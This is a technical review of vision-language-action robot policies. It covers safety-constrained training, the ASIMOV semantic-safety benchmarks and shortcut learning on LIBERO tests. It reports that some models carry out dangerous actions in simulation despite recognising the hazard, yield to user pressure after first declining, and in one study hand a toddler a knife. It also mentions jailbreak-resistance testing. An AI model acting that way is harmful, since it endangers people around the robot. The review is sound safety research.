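Knocking over the glass is a side effect, meaning harm to something the goal doesn't mention. LIBERO's goal conditions cover only the butter and the basket, so a rollout that spilled the water would count as a success. Demonstrations convey some unstated limits, since people steering a robot tend to avoid glasses. But if no glass stood near the butter in the demonstrations, the policy hasn't specifically learned to go around one.

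One remedy is to add the limits to training. SafeVLA, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes it, uses reinforcement learning to maximize reward while keeping several safety costs within budgets. In standard notation, the problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{j,t}\Big] \le d_j, \qquad j = 1,\dots,m$$

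Here *r* is the task reward at each step, *c* is one of *m* safety costs, *d* is the budget for that cost, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. For the butter, *r* could be 1 when the pack lands in the basket, and *c* could be 1 when a glass falls over. The constraint applies to the average over many rollouts, so ignoring γ, a budget of 0.05 would permit a glass to fall over in one rollout out of twenty.

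*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this approach often leaves some violations or makes the policy too cautious, because training keeps trading reward against cost. Its method learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can stay safe from its current state. Training optimizes for the task when the robot is well inside the safe region and for recovery when it is near the edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. The safety labels come from a VLM that scores scenes against a rubric, so the policy can miss the same hazards the VLM misses.

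*VLSA* (2025) argues that training of this kind discourages unsafe movements but cannot rule them out. It proposes a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs, without retraining the policy. This layer suits limits that developers can express geometrically, such as a minimum distance from the glass. It is less suited to a rule like "don't put the butter on the hot stove", which depends on what the objects are.

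Written rules can cover more of these cases. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark, which gives a VLM a situation and an instruction and asks whether the instruction is desirable. In some runs the model also received a "constitution", a list of rules for robots. Constitutions that a model had generated from data produced the highest agreement with human judgements, 84.3%, compared with rules written by people and with no rules.

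Rules about the robot's own body are harder to apply. The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 164 images paired with rules such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and the model has to point to the objects it may handle. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that the leading models of September 2025 broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Errors were most frequent on rules about the gripper's shape and type. A Gemini Robotics model trained on just 200 further examples, with reasoning that checked each object against the rule, had a lower violation rate than any of the others.

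### Answers about safety and actions on a robot

The first two ASIMOV benchmarks consist of questions and involve no robot movement. Using written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, Jindal and colleagues found that three large models identified the most likely injury with 92.3% accuracy on average. The best models scored only 74% when judging how a proposed action would change the risk. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), another question-based test, similarly finds that models can judge a risk correctly but fail to propose a workable way to handle it.

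Google DeepMind has since moved closer to testing behaviour. ASIMOV-Agentic, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), tests a planning model that directs a VLA policy. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the planner must refuse tasks that break operating rules, stop the robot in an emergency, avoid passing infeasible tasks to the policy, and ask for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. The benchmark therefore covers the missing butter and the two packs as well as the glass. The newest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests resistance to deliberate attempts to get around a robot's safeguards, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

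The eleven hazardous tasks in *SayDo* provide the most direct comparison between a model's answers and its actions. Each pairs a harmless request with a danger in the scene. In one, the user wants a knife moved off the chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. *SayDo* presented each task in six ways, all with the same information about the danger. These ranged from a chat question about an imagined robot to a simulated arm, where the model watched camera images and issued commands such as "pick" and "place" that conventional motion software carried out. If the model declined, a scripted user pressed it up to three times.

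Across six models, the average share of runs with a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, but only three of them showed a measurable increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 both reached 80% in the simulator, although their rates in chat were only 2% and 12%. Qwen3.8-27B was the least safe model throughout, with a rate of 42% in chat and 90% in the simulator. Claude Fable 5.2 and the two GPT models showed no measurable increase. A high rate of dangerous actions in chat was therefore a fair sign of danger in the simulator, but for the models with public weights, a low rate in chat was little evidence of safety there.

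Some of the gap may come from the scoring. When a model only had to say where the knife should go, it sometimes invented a knife block that wasn't in the scene, and nothing tested whether the plan would work. In the simulator, it had to put the knife in a place that existed. Failure to recognize the danger explains only part of the remaining gap, because the models had pointed out the hazard before acting in 55% of the dangerous runs with step-by-step control. With that control, they also gave in to the user about twice as often as in chat, usually after a reassurance that contained no new information. Fable 5.2 acted on the original request in only 2 of 220 such runs, but gave in under pressure in another 54.

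A stable result in *SayDo* doesn't guarantee safety on a robot whose surroundings are harder to interpret. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios designed to provoke failures. The models were nearly always safe in text. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The RoboHarm benchmark tested real robot arms with openly dangerous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task.

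Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose VLMs that choose a robot's next step. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) also tested VLA policies, using 91 simulated household scenes with a hazard and 12 without. Most of the VLMs recognized the risk when asked, but few refused when acting. The VLA policies caused little harm, but only because they could rarely do the tasks, so harm could increase as they become more skilful. Question-based tests would not detect that increase, because they can assess the planner but not a policy that outputs only movements.

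## Why imitation training can teach a policy to ignore its instruction

A policy can ignore an instruction even when it is clear, feasible and safe. If the people who recorded the training data always fetched the butter in a given scene, a policy can copy their actions there perfectly without reading the instruction. Information theory puts an upper limit on how much the instruction can help a policy predict the actions in such data. This limit explains why ignoring the instruction raises the training loss so little, but explaining why training produces policies that ignore it requires a further assumption.

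### How much an instruction can add

Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Let *v* be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the demonstrated action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, given the image, is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell)$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also the drop in uncertainty about the instruction when an observer who has the image learns the action:

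$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v,a)$$

The last term cannot be negative, because the instruction comes from a list of separate sentences. It follows that

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, use this inequality to compare two policies. The lowest imitation loss a policy can reach is the uncertainty about the action that remains given its inputs. That is *H*(*a* | *v*, ℓ) for a policy that uses both inputs and *H*(*a* | *v*) for one that uses only images, so

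$$H(a \mid v,\ell) \;\le\; H(a \mid v) \;\le\; H(a \mid v,\ell) + H(\ell \mid v)$$

The loss from ignoring the instruction is therefore at most the uncertainty about the instruction given the image.

Suppose a scene contains butter and soup. If the recordings show people fetching each equally often, the image leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction. If 95% of the recordings are of butter, it leaves

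$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose a policy is trained on recordings of a robot fetching either butter or soup, as instructed, from the same scene. If every recording shows butter, the policy can learn what to fetch from the scene alone, so the instruction adds no information. If 95% show butter and 5% show soup, a policy that matched these frequencies without reading the instruction would fetch the butter 95% of the time, whatever the user asked for. Its average log loss would be only 0.29 bits per recording higher than if it used the instruction, yet it would fulfil just 5% of requests for soup.

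The loss also averages over every frame of a recording, and most frames reveal the task. Once the arm is halfway to the soup, the image shows where it is going. If the 1 bit of uncertainty lasts for the first tenth of the frames, ignoring the instruction adds only 0.1 bits to the average loss, even though the robot's actions in those frames determine which object it fetches.

The limit can also be higher than the information the instruction adds about the movement. If half the recordings say "put the butter in the basket" and half say "place the butter in the basket", the wording carries 1 bit of uncertainty but makes no difference to the movement. Paraphrasing the instructions therefore doesn't make them any more useful for predicting what the robot should do.

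### Policies trained on images alone

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy could perform without instructions. They trained one VLA policy in the usual way and another on images alone. They trained both on recordings made in simulation and ran the same tests on them, including 24 household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark.

| Test | Images alone | Images and instructions |
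|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

LIBERO-Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene, whereas each scene in the other LIBERO suites has one task. A policy that guessed among the ten tasks would succeed about 10% of the time, almost exactly the image-only policy's success rate. The image can replace the instruction only when it reveals the task. Xu and colleagues emphasize that each recording pairs many images with a single instruction, but that is also true of LIBERO-Goal, so it does not explain the difference.

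These results show what a policy can do without instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The policy trained with instructions scored 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal, so it used them at least there. When each scene has one task, a policy that reads the instruction and one that doesn't can reach the same loss, so training permits both. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the information limit prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction.

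Another experiment used two large sets of real robot recordings. The image-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, while the ordinary policy, which also received instructions, reached 0.08. The paper calls these losses comparable, but the first is more than 60% higher, so instructions probably mattered more in this varied data than in RoboCasa. Even a modest difference in training loss can accompany a large difference in behaviour. In simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while the ordinary policy succeeded 55.2% of the time.

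### Fragmented datasets

Large robot datasets contain many scenes and many tasks, but few combinations of the two. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings that different laboratories made separately. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one component dataset. A policy can therefore recognize the laboratory from the background or camera angle and use that to narrow down the task. When the researchers asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different component dataset.

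Their mathematical model has two equally large datasets with no tasks and no camera angles in common. Within each dataset, task and angle vary independently. The correlation between task *u* and angle *c* across the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

$$\bar{I}(u,c) = \frac{2I(u,c)}{H(u)+H(c)} = \frac{4}{D+4}$$

where *D* adds up the entropies of task and angle within each dataset. With one task and one angle per dataset, *D* is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With five equally common tasks per dataset it falls to 0.46.

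The camera angle still reveals which dataset a recording came from, which provides exactly 1 bit of information. But with five tasks per dataset, knowing the angle leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the task, so the policy needs another source of information to identify it. Adding more camera angles to each dataset also lowers the correlation on this scale, but it doesn't change the uncertainty about the task, so based on the information limit alone, it should not help.

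Xing and colleagues built pairs of training sets from LIBERO-Spatial, each pairing certain bowl positions with certain camera angles, and then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. π0 and MiniVLA, a small VLA policy, relied less on the angle when each set had more angles or more bowl positions, and when the two sets were more alike. A policy without language input did not benefit from more bowl positions. Varied angles may have helped because they are harder to use as a cue, which the information limit does not take into account.

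The researchers had removed the second bowl from these scenes, so a policy could have found the right bowl without reading the instruction. Policies that followed the camera angle ignored both the visible bowl and the instruction.

Greater variety in the training data reduced performance when it was correlated with the task. In a set of ten tasks, increasing the number of camera angles from two to ten, one for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success to zero in tests that swapped the angles between tasks. The extra angles had made the task easier to guess from the image.

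In a test on a real arm, π0 was trained on recordings of two objects, each filmed from only one of two cameras. When the cameras were swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. Human raters scored its shortcut behaviour 0.6 on average, where 1 means that it clearly did the other task. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75% and reduced the shortcut score to 0. The original objects still appeared from one camera each, so the policy had learned from the third object that the camera does not determine the task. The test was small, with 20 recordings per original object and ten trials per condition.

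### Why training might prefer the shortcut

Xu and colleagues argue that training ends at the image-only policy because it is simpler. The argument needs this further assumption because the inequality compares only the lowest losses that two kinds of policy can reach and doesn't show which kind training will find.

There is some theoretical support for the assumption. Xing and colleagues analyse a linear policy that predicts the action from a task feature *u* and an irrelevant feature *c*, such as camera angle. If both weights start at zero, the first training step depends on how strongly each feature varies together with the action:

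$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_u} = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,u), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,c)$$

If the two datasets' camera angles are twice as far apart, the second gradient roughly doubles, so the policy learns to use the angle faster. In Open X-Embodiment, instructions from different datasets resemble one another more than the images do, which would favour the image as the cue. But a VLA policy is not linear, and its VLM has already been trained extensively on language instead of starting from zero weights, so a short instruction could be the easier cue.

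Imitation learning had a similar problem before VLA policies existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives better. The paper uses the term "causal misidentification" for cases where a policy fails because it has mistaken the causes of the expert's actions.

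Extra information can improve a network's imitation but make its driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving a network the car's past positions improved its predictions on held-out recordings. In simulated driving, however, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the network without that information. *PerturBot* (2026) describes an equivalent failure in robot arms, in which a gripper that has closed on nothing may lift anyway because closing always preceded lifting in the demonstrations.

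*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) objects that researchers often confuse causality with covariate shift, which is a change in the situations a policy meets between training and use. It accepts the causal explanation when the expert is influenced by a factor hidden from the policy, in which case even unlimited data would not help. For a VLA policy, the person usually reached for the soup because of the instruction, which the policy also receives. The problem is then mostly that the training data lacks some combinations of scene and instruction, so recordings that pair familiar scenes with different instructions should help, as the third object did for π0.

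### When the name predicts the place

The argument so far concerns the scene shortcut, in which the policy does the scene's usual task. It cannot explain the instruction shortcut, because a policy that goes to the butter's old position when asked for butter has used the instruction. What it has ignored is where the butter stands now. The same inequality applies with the roles changed. If *p* is the position of the named object, then

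$$I(a;p \mid \ell) \le H(p \mid \ell)$$

If the butter was always in the same spot during training, the policy can infer its position from its name. The right-hand side is then zero, and locating the butter in the image does not reduce the training loss.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting policy as a lookup that matches the instruction to the most similar one from training and carries out the movements that went with it. The policy still uses the camera image to adjust the details of those movements. When the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly, π0.5 adjusted its reach for the shift, but it reached for the wrong object, the one now near the named object's old position.

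A noun can predict the action as well as the position. According to *PerturBot*, a familiar noun can trigger the action paired with it in training even when the instruction uses a different verb. If every recording that mentions the drawer shows someone opening it, a policy can learn to open the drawer without distinguishing "open" from "close".

Which shortcuts fit the recordings depends on what varies in them:

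| Training data | Scene shortcut fits | Instruction shortcut fits |
|---|---|---|
| One task per scene, object always in the same place | Yes | Yes |
| Several tasks per scene, objects always in the same places | No | Yes |
| One task per scene, object in varying places | Yes | No |
| Several tasks per scene, objects in independently varying places | No | No |

LIBERO-Goal belongs in the second row, so a policy has to read the instruction but can treat it as a label for a memorized destination. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible. That would discourage the scene shortcut, but discouraging the instruction shortcut also requires varying the objects' positions.

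Adding more demonstrations of the same kind changes neither quantity. Chen and colleagues trained policies on between 25% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations. Even with all of them, the success rate after exchanging objects or changing the task remained at least 34 percentage points below the rate on the standard test.

### Why policies trained on the same data differ

Both shortcuts fit LIBERO-Object, and policies differ in which one they learn. Zhang and colleagues kept the scenes unchanged but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT went to the location for the scene's usual task in all 100 rollouts, while π0 went to the requested object's training position in 197 of 200. The information limits are properties of the data, so they cannot explain this difference.

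In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) compared policies more directly by training several on the same two LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Each task had its own camera angle during training, and the angles were swapped for testing. They repeated the experiment in RoboTwin, another simulator, with background colour instead of camera angle as the misleading cue. The shortcut rate is the share of these test rollouts in which the policy attempted the task that matched the cue. Each number below is an average over three training runs.

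| Policy | Shortcut rate, camera angle | Success, camera angle | Shortcut rate, background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 17% | 4% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older VLM | 45% | 4% | 100% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5 but never took the shortcut here. However, it completed the task in only 10% of rollouts with exchanged angles. Its variants suggest that both the VLM and earlier training of the action expert affect how often a policy takes the shortcut. A more capable VLM does not necessarily make the shortcut less likely. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the VLMs tested, but a version of SmolVLA that used it also took the shortcut often.

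Chance also affects the outcome. For the SmolVLA variant with an untrained action expert, the 17% average has a standard deviation of 28 points across the three runs. That spread would be consistent with one run at about 50% and two near zero, though all three used the same data and design.

SmolVLA can take scene shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues found that a version trained on LIBERO went to the location of the scene's usual task in 167 of 200 rollouts. How easily a policy takes a shortcut depends on the cue as well as the network. In real-robot tests by Gerigk and colleagues, SmolVLA took no shortcuts when only the colour of a cup hinted at the task, but its shortcut rate was 27.5% when a towel in the background gave the same hint.

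π0 and π0.5 were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but when Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another, π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 rollouts and π0 in none. Earlier training may explain part of this difference, because the two networks already differed in how well they linked names to moved objects before they saw any LIBERO data.

*APT* offers a possible cause, arguing that an untrained action expert quickly picks up visual shortcuts and that its training signal then damages the VLM's knowledge of language. π0.5 blocks that signal and π0 does not, although the two also differ in their training data. In the paper's pick-and-place tests with unfamiliar objects, ordinary joint training reached 56% success, and blocking the signal while leaving the VLM unchanged raised this only to 58%. Training the action expert on images alone, then adding instructions and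 training everything together, raised it to 84%. An early stage without language can therefore make a policy better at following instructions later, perhaps because the action expert no longer has to learn how to move and which information to use at the same time.

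## Simulation tests that change the instruction or move the object

The standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks almost exactly, so a policy can pass it by following instructions or by taking either shortcut. Researchers can tell these policies apart only by changing the instruction or the scene in a way that would make the policies behave differently.

Suppose developers trained a policy to fetch butter in one scene and soup in another, and both objects are present in both scenes. In the butter scene, the policy would reach for the following, depending on what it had learned:

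| Test in the butter scene | Policy that follows the instruction | Policy with a scene shortcut | Policy with an instruction shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for butter, as in training | Butter | Butter | Butter |
| Give a blank instruction | Nothing in particular | Butter | Hard to predict |
| Ask for soup | Soup | Butter | The soup's place in its own training scene |
| Swap butter and soup, ask for butter | Butter | Soup | Soup |

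Even on the altered tests, a success rate does not distinguish fetching the wrong object from dropping the right one, so the more informative studies also record which object the gripper touched or where it first closed.

### Removing or rewording the instruction

The mildest change is to reword the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite LIBERO's instructions, for example by adding irrelevant conversation or describing an object instead of naming it. Across ten policies, success rates fell by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change tested. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. This could mean either that the policy understands paraphrases or that it ignores its instructions, in which case rewording them would have little effect.

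In a more revealing test, Fang, Feng and colleagues gave blank instructions to the officially released LIBERO versions of three policies. With normal instructions, all three succeed in more than 94% of rollouts.

| Success with a blank instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
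| LIBERO-Long | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Average | 69.1% | 51.7% | 18.5% |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did as well on LIBERO-Object as it did with one, but no policy did better than guessing on LIBERO-Goal. Fei and colleagues also tested blank instructions, but they report a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on LIBERO-Long. The table's figures for LIBERO-Goal are more plausible, because the scene does not reveal the task.

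As with the policies trained on images alone, a high score with a blank instruction doesn't show that a policy ignores an instruction when it receives one. π0's low score is also ambiguous. A blank instruction is unlike anything in the training data and may disrupt the policy. A policy with an instruction shortcut would also score low, because it needs the object's name to recall a place. The relocation tests below suggest that π0 has such a shortcut.

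Fei and colleagues also replaced all the camera images with black frames, and success fell to nearly zero. This makes it less likely that these policies replay stored movements regardless of the scene, though black frames could also disrupt a policy that does.

### Asking for a different object in the same scene

In target replacement tests, the scene stays the same but the instruction names a different object that is visible and within reach. Fei and colleagues requested tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to fetch alphabet soup, and made similar changes to other tasks. Success fell almost to zero, and in the rollouts they inspected, the policies still tended to go for the original object.

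Fang, Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens with their benchmark LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. In fifteen tasks, the target is an object that was only background in training. Ten tasks ask for a different object in the LIBERO-Object scenes, ten are longer tasks, and fifteen use objects that do not appear in LIBERO's training data. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. For every attempt, the researchers checked whether the gripper touched the object for the new task and whether the robot completed that task, and they checked the same two things for the task that the policy had learned in that scene. The table shows averages over the four groups of tasks and includes X-VLA, a smaller policy that the researchers fine-tuned on LIBERO themselves.

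| Policy | Touched the new object (grounding rate) | Completed the new task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The right-hand column is the strongest evidence in these tests that policies pursue wrong goals. A robot that picks up the old object, carries it to the right place and releases it can perform that kind of movement, so a lack of that skill doesn't explain its failure. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 completed the old task more than 90% of the time after touching the old object, but π0.5 completed the new task less than half the time after touching the new one.

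Some of the failures in the table may also be capability failures. π0 completed neither task in at least 45% of rollouts, π0.5 in at least 26% and OpenVLA-OFT in at least 21%. These are minimums because a single rollout can complete both tasks. When an object is missing from LIBERO's training data, a policy may also fail to connect the name to the object, and it could then fall back on the old task.

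Averages also hide large differences between groups of tasks. On the long tasks, X-VLA completed the new task in 47.6% of rollouts and the old one in 9.1%. On the LIBERO-Object scenes, it never completed the new task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues also plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials of a task. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With a new instruction, they were spread between the requested object and the usual one, and with a blank instruction, most were near the usual object. So the instruction influenced π0.5, but often not enough to change which object it took.

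Removing the old object from the scene doubled the average success rate on the tasks with background objects and raised the average grounding rate from 39.0% to 64.4%. The grounding rate rose from 70.9% to 92.7% for π0 and from 39.3% to 68.5% for π0.5, so these policies could find the requested object more often than their behaviour with the old object present suggests. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 6.8% to 31.9%, but still failed to touch the requested object in about two thirds of its rollouts.

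### Asking for a different destination or action

LIBERO-CF mostly changes which object the robot should fetch. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, also changed other parts of the instruction, creating 59 new tasks in unchanged LIBERO scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Its success depended on what had changed:

| What the new instruction changes | Example | Success of π0.5 |
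|---|---|---|
| The action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 31.7% |
| The object to move | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 29.3% |
| Which of two identical bowls to move | The one beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 11.0% |
| The destination | The stove instead of the plate | 0% (of 260 rollouts) |

Results vary even within one row. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 rollouts and the bottom drawer in none. It succeeded in 3 of 160 rollouts that called for moving a ramekin or cookie box instead of the bowl, but in 37.7% of the object changes in the LIBERO-Object scenes.

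Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 never redirects to the new destination. However, their test records only whether the robot completes the new task, so a robot that carried the bowl towards the stove but dropped it on the way would also score zero. The test is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong goal than LIBERO-CF, which also records whether the robot completes the old task. The scores for π0, π0-FAST and SmolVLA are even harder to interpret, because the versions in this study succeeded on fewer than half of the original LIBERO tasks.

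Fine-tuning gives some indication of whether π0.5 was capable of the new tasks. After training on 56 demonstrations of one new task, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. Shah and colleagues would count a model as capable of a task if it needed only a little extra training, but 56 demonstrations are about as many as LIBERO provides per task, so this result is inconclusive. Training on five new tasks together with one original task raised average success on the new ones only from 0% to 28%.

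Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on when each was a separate task. When the instruction asked for one and then the other, the policy consistently failed and produced fragments of familiar movements. It therefore failed at combining the steps. If it had been pursuing another goal, it would have settled on one competent alternative behavior.

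### Moving the object

The third kind of test keeps the instruction and moves the object. Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, which are probably metres, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup without changing the instruction, and the policy picked up the soup.

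Zhang and colleagues ran six policies on a stricter position test from Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-PRO. In the LIBERO-Object scenes, the test swaps the requested object with another, so a different object is in the familiar place. Average success across three suites was 31.7% for π0.5 and between 0% and 11.2% for the other five policies. All six score between 85.5% and 97.7% on the standard test. The two groups' results do not match exactly. For position changes on LIBERO-Goal, Zhou and colleagues report no successes for π0, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 14.0%.

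Results depend heavily on the size and kind of change. LIBERO-Plus also has a layout test, which adds distracting objects or shifts the target, and π0 reached the requested object in 90.4% of those rollouts. It never did so in the LIBERO-Object scenes of LIBERO-PRO, where the objects trade places. LIBERO-Plus tested its two layout changes separately and found that extra objects hardly affected π0 and several other policies, while moving the target caused a large drop. A policy described as "robust to layout changes" can therefore still fail when the target is moved to the other side of the table.

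To measure the effect of distance more directly, Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in LIBERO-Goal to six new places each and left their usual places empty. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the policy reached for the object in its new place.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
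| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

The usual place was empty in these scenes, so the policies can go wrong even without a familiar object there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy uses the instruction to move the arm towards the usual place, then uses the camera images to adjust the last part of the movement. That would explain why some policies can still grasp an object that has moved a short distance but miss one that has moved farther. The goal "go to the usual place and grasp what is near it" fits the results for both short and long displacements, whereas "go to the usual place" fits only the long ones.

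### Where the gripper first closes

The position test cannot distinguish the two shortcuts, because both send the arm to the same spot when two objects have swapped places. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which the scene stays the same but the instruction names a different object in it. They chose five LIBERO-Object tasks in which the scene's usual target, the newly requested object, and the spot where that object stood in its own training scene are all in different places.

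They recorded when the gripper's command first changed from open to closed, and counted the object nearest the gripper at that moment as the policy's choice. The next table shows how many rollouts had the gripper first close in each location. TurboVLA is a small policy built for speed.

| Policy | Rollouts per test | Objects swapped: usual place | Objects swapped: requested object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's usual place | New request: requested object |
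|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The five policies other than π0.5 had almost identical results in the swap test. When given new requests, however, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA took the scene shortcut, while the three π policies mostly took the instruction shortcut. This explains how π0 can depend heavily on having an instruction and still fail to find the object named in it.

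Even π0.5's 42 correct reaches may overstate its ability. LIBERO-Object always puts the requested object in one of two places. In two of the five tasks, the swap moved the object from one of these places to the other, where the policy might have learned to send the arm regardless of which object is there. Fourteen of the 42 reaches come from those two tasks.

The two fixed places also complicate the LIBERO-CF results. In its LIBERO-Object scenes, π0 touched the old object in 59.4% of rollouts. A scene shortcut would explain this, but so would an instruction shortcut if the old object now stands in the newly requested object's usual place. Completing the old task is therefore good evidence that the policy pursued a wrong goal, but it does not always show which shortcut was responsible.

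Zhang and colleagues also repeated three parts of LIBERO-CF with π0.5, and their success rates were within half a percentage point of the originals. On the tasks with background objects, the gripper first closed on the requested object in 30.3% of rollouts, whereas Fang, Feng and colleagues had counted a touch of that object in 39.3%. Some of those touches were probably accidental or came after the policy had tried something else.

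The first close is also an imperfect measure. When objects in LIBERO-Goal moved by 20 to 30 cm, π0.5 first closed on the right object in 55% of rollouts but completed the task in 57.5%, so it must sometimes have missed and recovered. The measure also does not capture what happens after the grasp. In the position test on LIBERO-Spatial, SmolVLA reached the right object in 88.8% of rollouts but never completed the task, possibly because it placed the object badly or took it to the wrong destination.

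### Words that trigger a movement

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar shortcut outside LIBERO. In its coffee-making task, the robot chooses between two objects, one above the other, so a random choice would be right half the time. The instruction identifies the target by position ("top" or "bottom") or colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, the robot moved down when the instruction said "red". The test used new pairings of instruction and layout, such as a request for the red object when it was at the top. The policies had practised with both objects and both positions, so the test required no unfamiliar movement.

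| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T N1.6, a policy from Nvidia, scored 100% on the position words and 5% on the colour words. Guessing between red and blue would be right about half the time, so poor colour recognition alone cannot explain the 5%. The policy had apparently learned that "red" means "move down", and it moved down even when the red object was at the top. The perfect score on position words is weak evidence that the policy recognises objects, since it could follow "top" by moving up without identifying any of them.

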